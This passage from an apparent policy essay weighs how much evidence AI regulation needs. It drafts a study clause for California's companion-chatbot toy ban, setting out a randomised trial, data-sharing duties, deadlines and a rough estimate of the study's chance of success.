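The Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, wants policymakers to address real harms rather than perceived threats. Utah Policy's *Sutherland Institute report calls for fact-based approach to AI policy in Utah* (2026) summarises its December report, in which Ford Copple and Bill Duncan argue that speculation and fear too often overshadow credible research. They cite a survey in which 62% of people who don't use AI worried about its long-term effects on society, compared with 36% of those who do. Using AI may calm people's fears, but worried people could equally be avoiding it, and neither group's opinion is strong evidence of what the long-term effects will be.

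Utah's AI office takes the related position that the state "cannot regulate what we do not yet understand". A good argument for this is that early rules can target the wrong problem, and companies that have paid to comply with a bad rule may then defend it against competitors. For example, an early rule on deepfakes might have required a watermark that a screenshot removes.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can lead governments to neglect the risks hardest to study. They pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argued that the first AI rules should help people identify and study risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents.

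The history of tobacco doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence today is stalling, and governments have overreacted to some new technologies. The more persuasive argument is that waiting doesn't help if companies keep the facts to themselves. After nearly two decades of light regulation in private spaceflight, companies still wouldn't tell RAND which safety standards they used.

Rules meant to produce evidence can fail too. The EU required companies to report on their scanning of private messages, but nobody could compare the resulting figures. A reporting duty is worthwhile only if someone has defined the measurements and expects to use them in a decision.

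How much evidence a legislature should require depends on the rule. A ban can deprive millions of people of something useful, so it needs a fairly strong case or a real plan to learn from it. California's toy ban falls short on both counts, because legislators passed it with little evidence and it won't produce much. A duty to keep incident records is much less burdensome and is easy to repeal, so weaker evidence can justify it. Utah takes a workable middle position by waiving rules for companies that agree to share data.

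### A study clause for California's toy ban

California could still add a study. The draft below assumes the legislature passes it by 1 July 2027 as an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

> 1. **Question.** The study shall determine whether using a toy with a companion chatbot at home for a year raises the share of children who rarely play with other children by at least five percentage points. It shall also test how often such toys give dangerous or sexual answers in long conversations.
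> 2. **Trial.** Up to 1,700 children aged 4 to 9 may take part with a parent's consent. A lottery shall decide which half receive a toy at the start. The ban does not apply to making, importing, lending, repairing or updating toys for the trial. An independent ethics board may stop the trial.
> 3. **Study body.** The State Auditor shall choose a university by open competition. The research team must not have taken money from a toy or AI company in the past five years.
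> 4. **Budget.** The State Auditor receives $10 million for the whole study when this section takes effect.
> 5. **Data.** Before 1 January 2033, no company may sell such a toy in California unless it has given the study body test copies, a history of software versions and all complaints and injury reports from other states. Suppliers to the trial shall also hand over complete conversations, with parents' consent.
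> 6. **Dates.** The study body shall publish laboratory results by 31 December 2028 and a final report by 1 February 2030. By 1 June 2030 it shall repeat the laboratory tests on the newest toys and report whether its findings still apply.
> 7. **Response.** By 1 May 2030 the state's Health and Human Services Agency shall reply to each recommendation and publish a draft safety standard.
> 8. **Expiry.** The ban ends on 1 January 2031 or six months after the Auditor certifies that the final report answers section 1, whichever is later, but no later than 1 January 2032.

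With 1,700 places, the trial would still have the 680 children it needs in each group if one in five dropped out. The budget is a rough guess. At $4,000 per child, the trial would cost $6.8 million, leaving $3.2 million for laboratory tests, the Auditor's work and overruns.

The timetable allows four months to choose a university, six to recruit families, twelve for home use and nine to write and publish the report. Legislators would then have seven months before their session ends on 31 August 2030. An ordinary bill passed by then would take effect on 1 January 2031, when the ban is due to end. If the study clause were passed as an ordinary bill in 2027, it would start six months later, and the final report would arrive in the last month of the session. The urgency vote is therefore worth seeking, and it is plausible because SB 867 passed with only one vote against it.

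The table tests the draft against earlier failures.

| Earlier failure | The draft's answer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to study California's police camera ban | A specific question, study body and due date | The trial may give an unclear answer |
| French operators rarely checked for missed events | Complete conversations, including those the toy's filters passed | Parents may refuse to share them |
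| Spacecraft companies withheld safety records | No sales before 2033 without the data | Some companies may prefer to wait |
| The US privacy board lost its members | The Auditor runs the competition | A later legislature could take back unspent money |
| Audits of phone-records powers covered old conduct | New laboratory tests in mid-2030 | A company may release a new model that summer |
| New York's schools study came thirteen months late | An extension of up to a year | A longer delay would still let the ban lapse |
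| Congress kept extending the fentanyl ban on weak evidence | A published reply and a draft standard | Legislators can ignore both |

Section 5 has to outlast the ban, or companies could wait until 2031 and sell without sharing anything. The complaints from other states also matter, because the trial is too small to detect very rare harms.

Suppose the report has an 85% chance of arriving in time, a 75% chance of answering the question and a 60% chance of being used. If the repeated tests keep 80% of the findings valid, the study has about a 31% chance of success, just above the one-in-four threshold from the interview example. Without those tests, if only half the findings stayed valid, the chance would fall to about 19% and a permanent ban would be the better choice. These probabilities are guesses, and the threshold may not apply to toys, whose harms and benefits may be quite different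 from those of interview software. But the estimates suggest that even a careful clause leaves little room for error, and that the cheap tests near the end could matter as much as the expensive trial.
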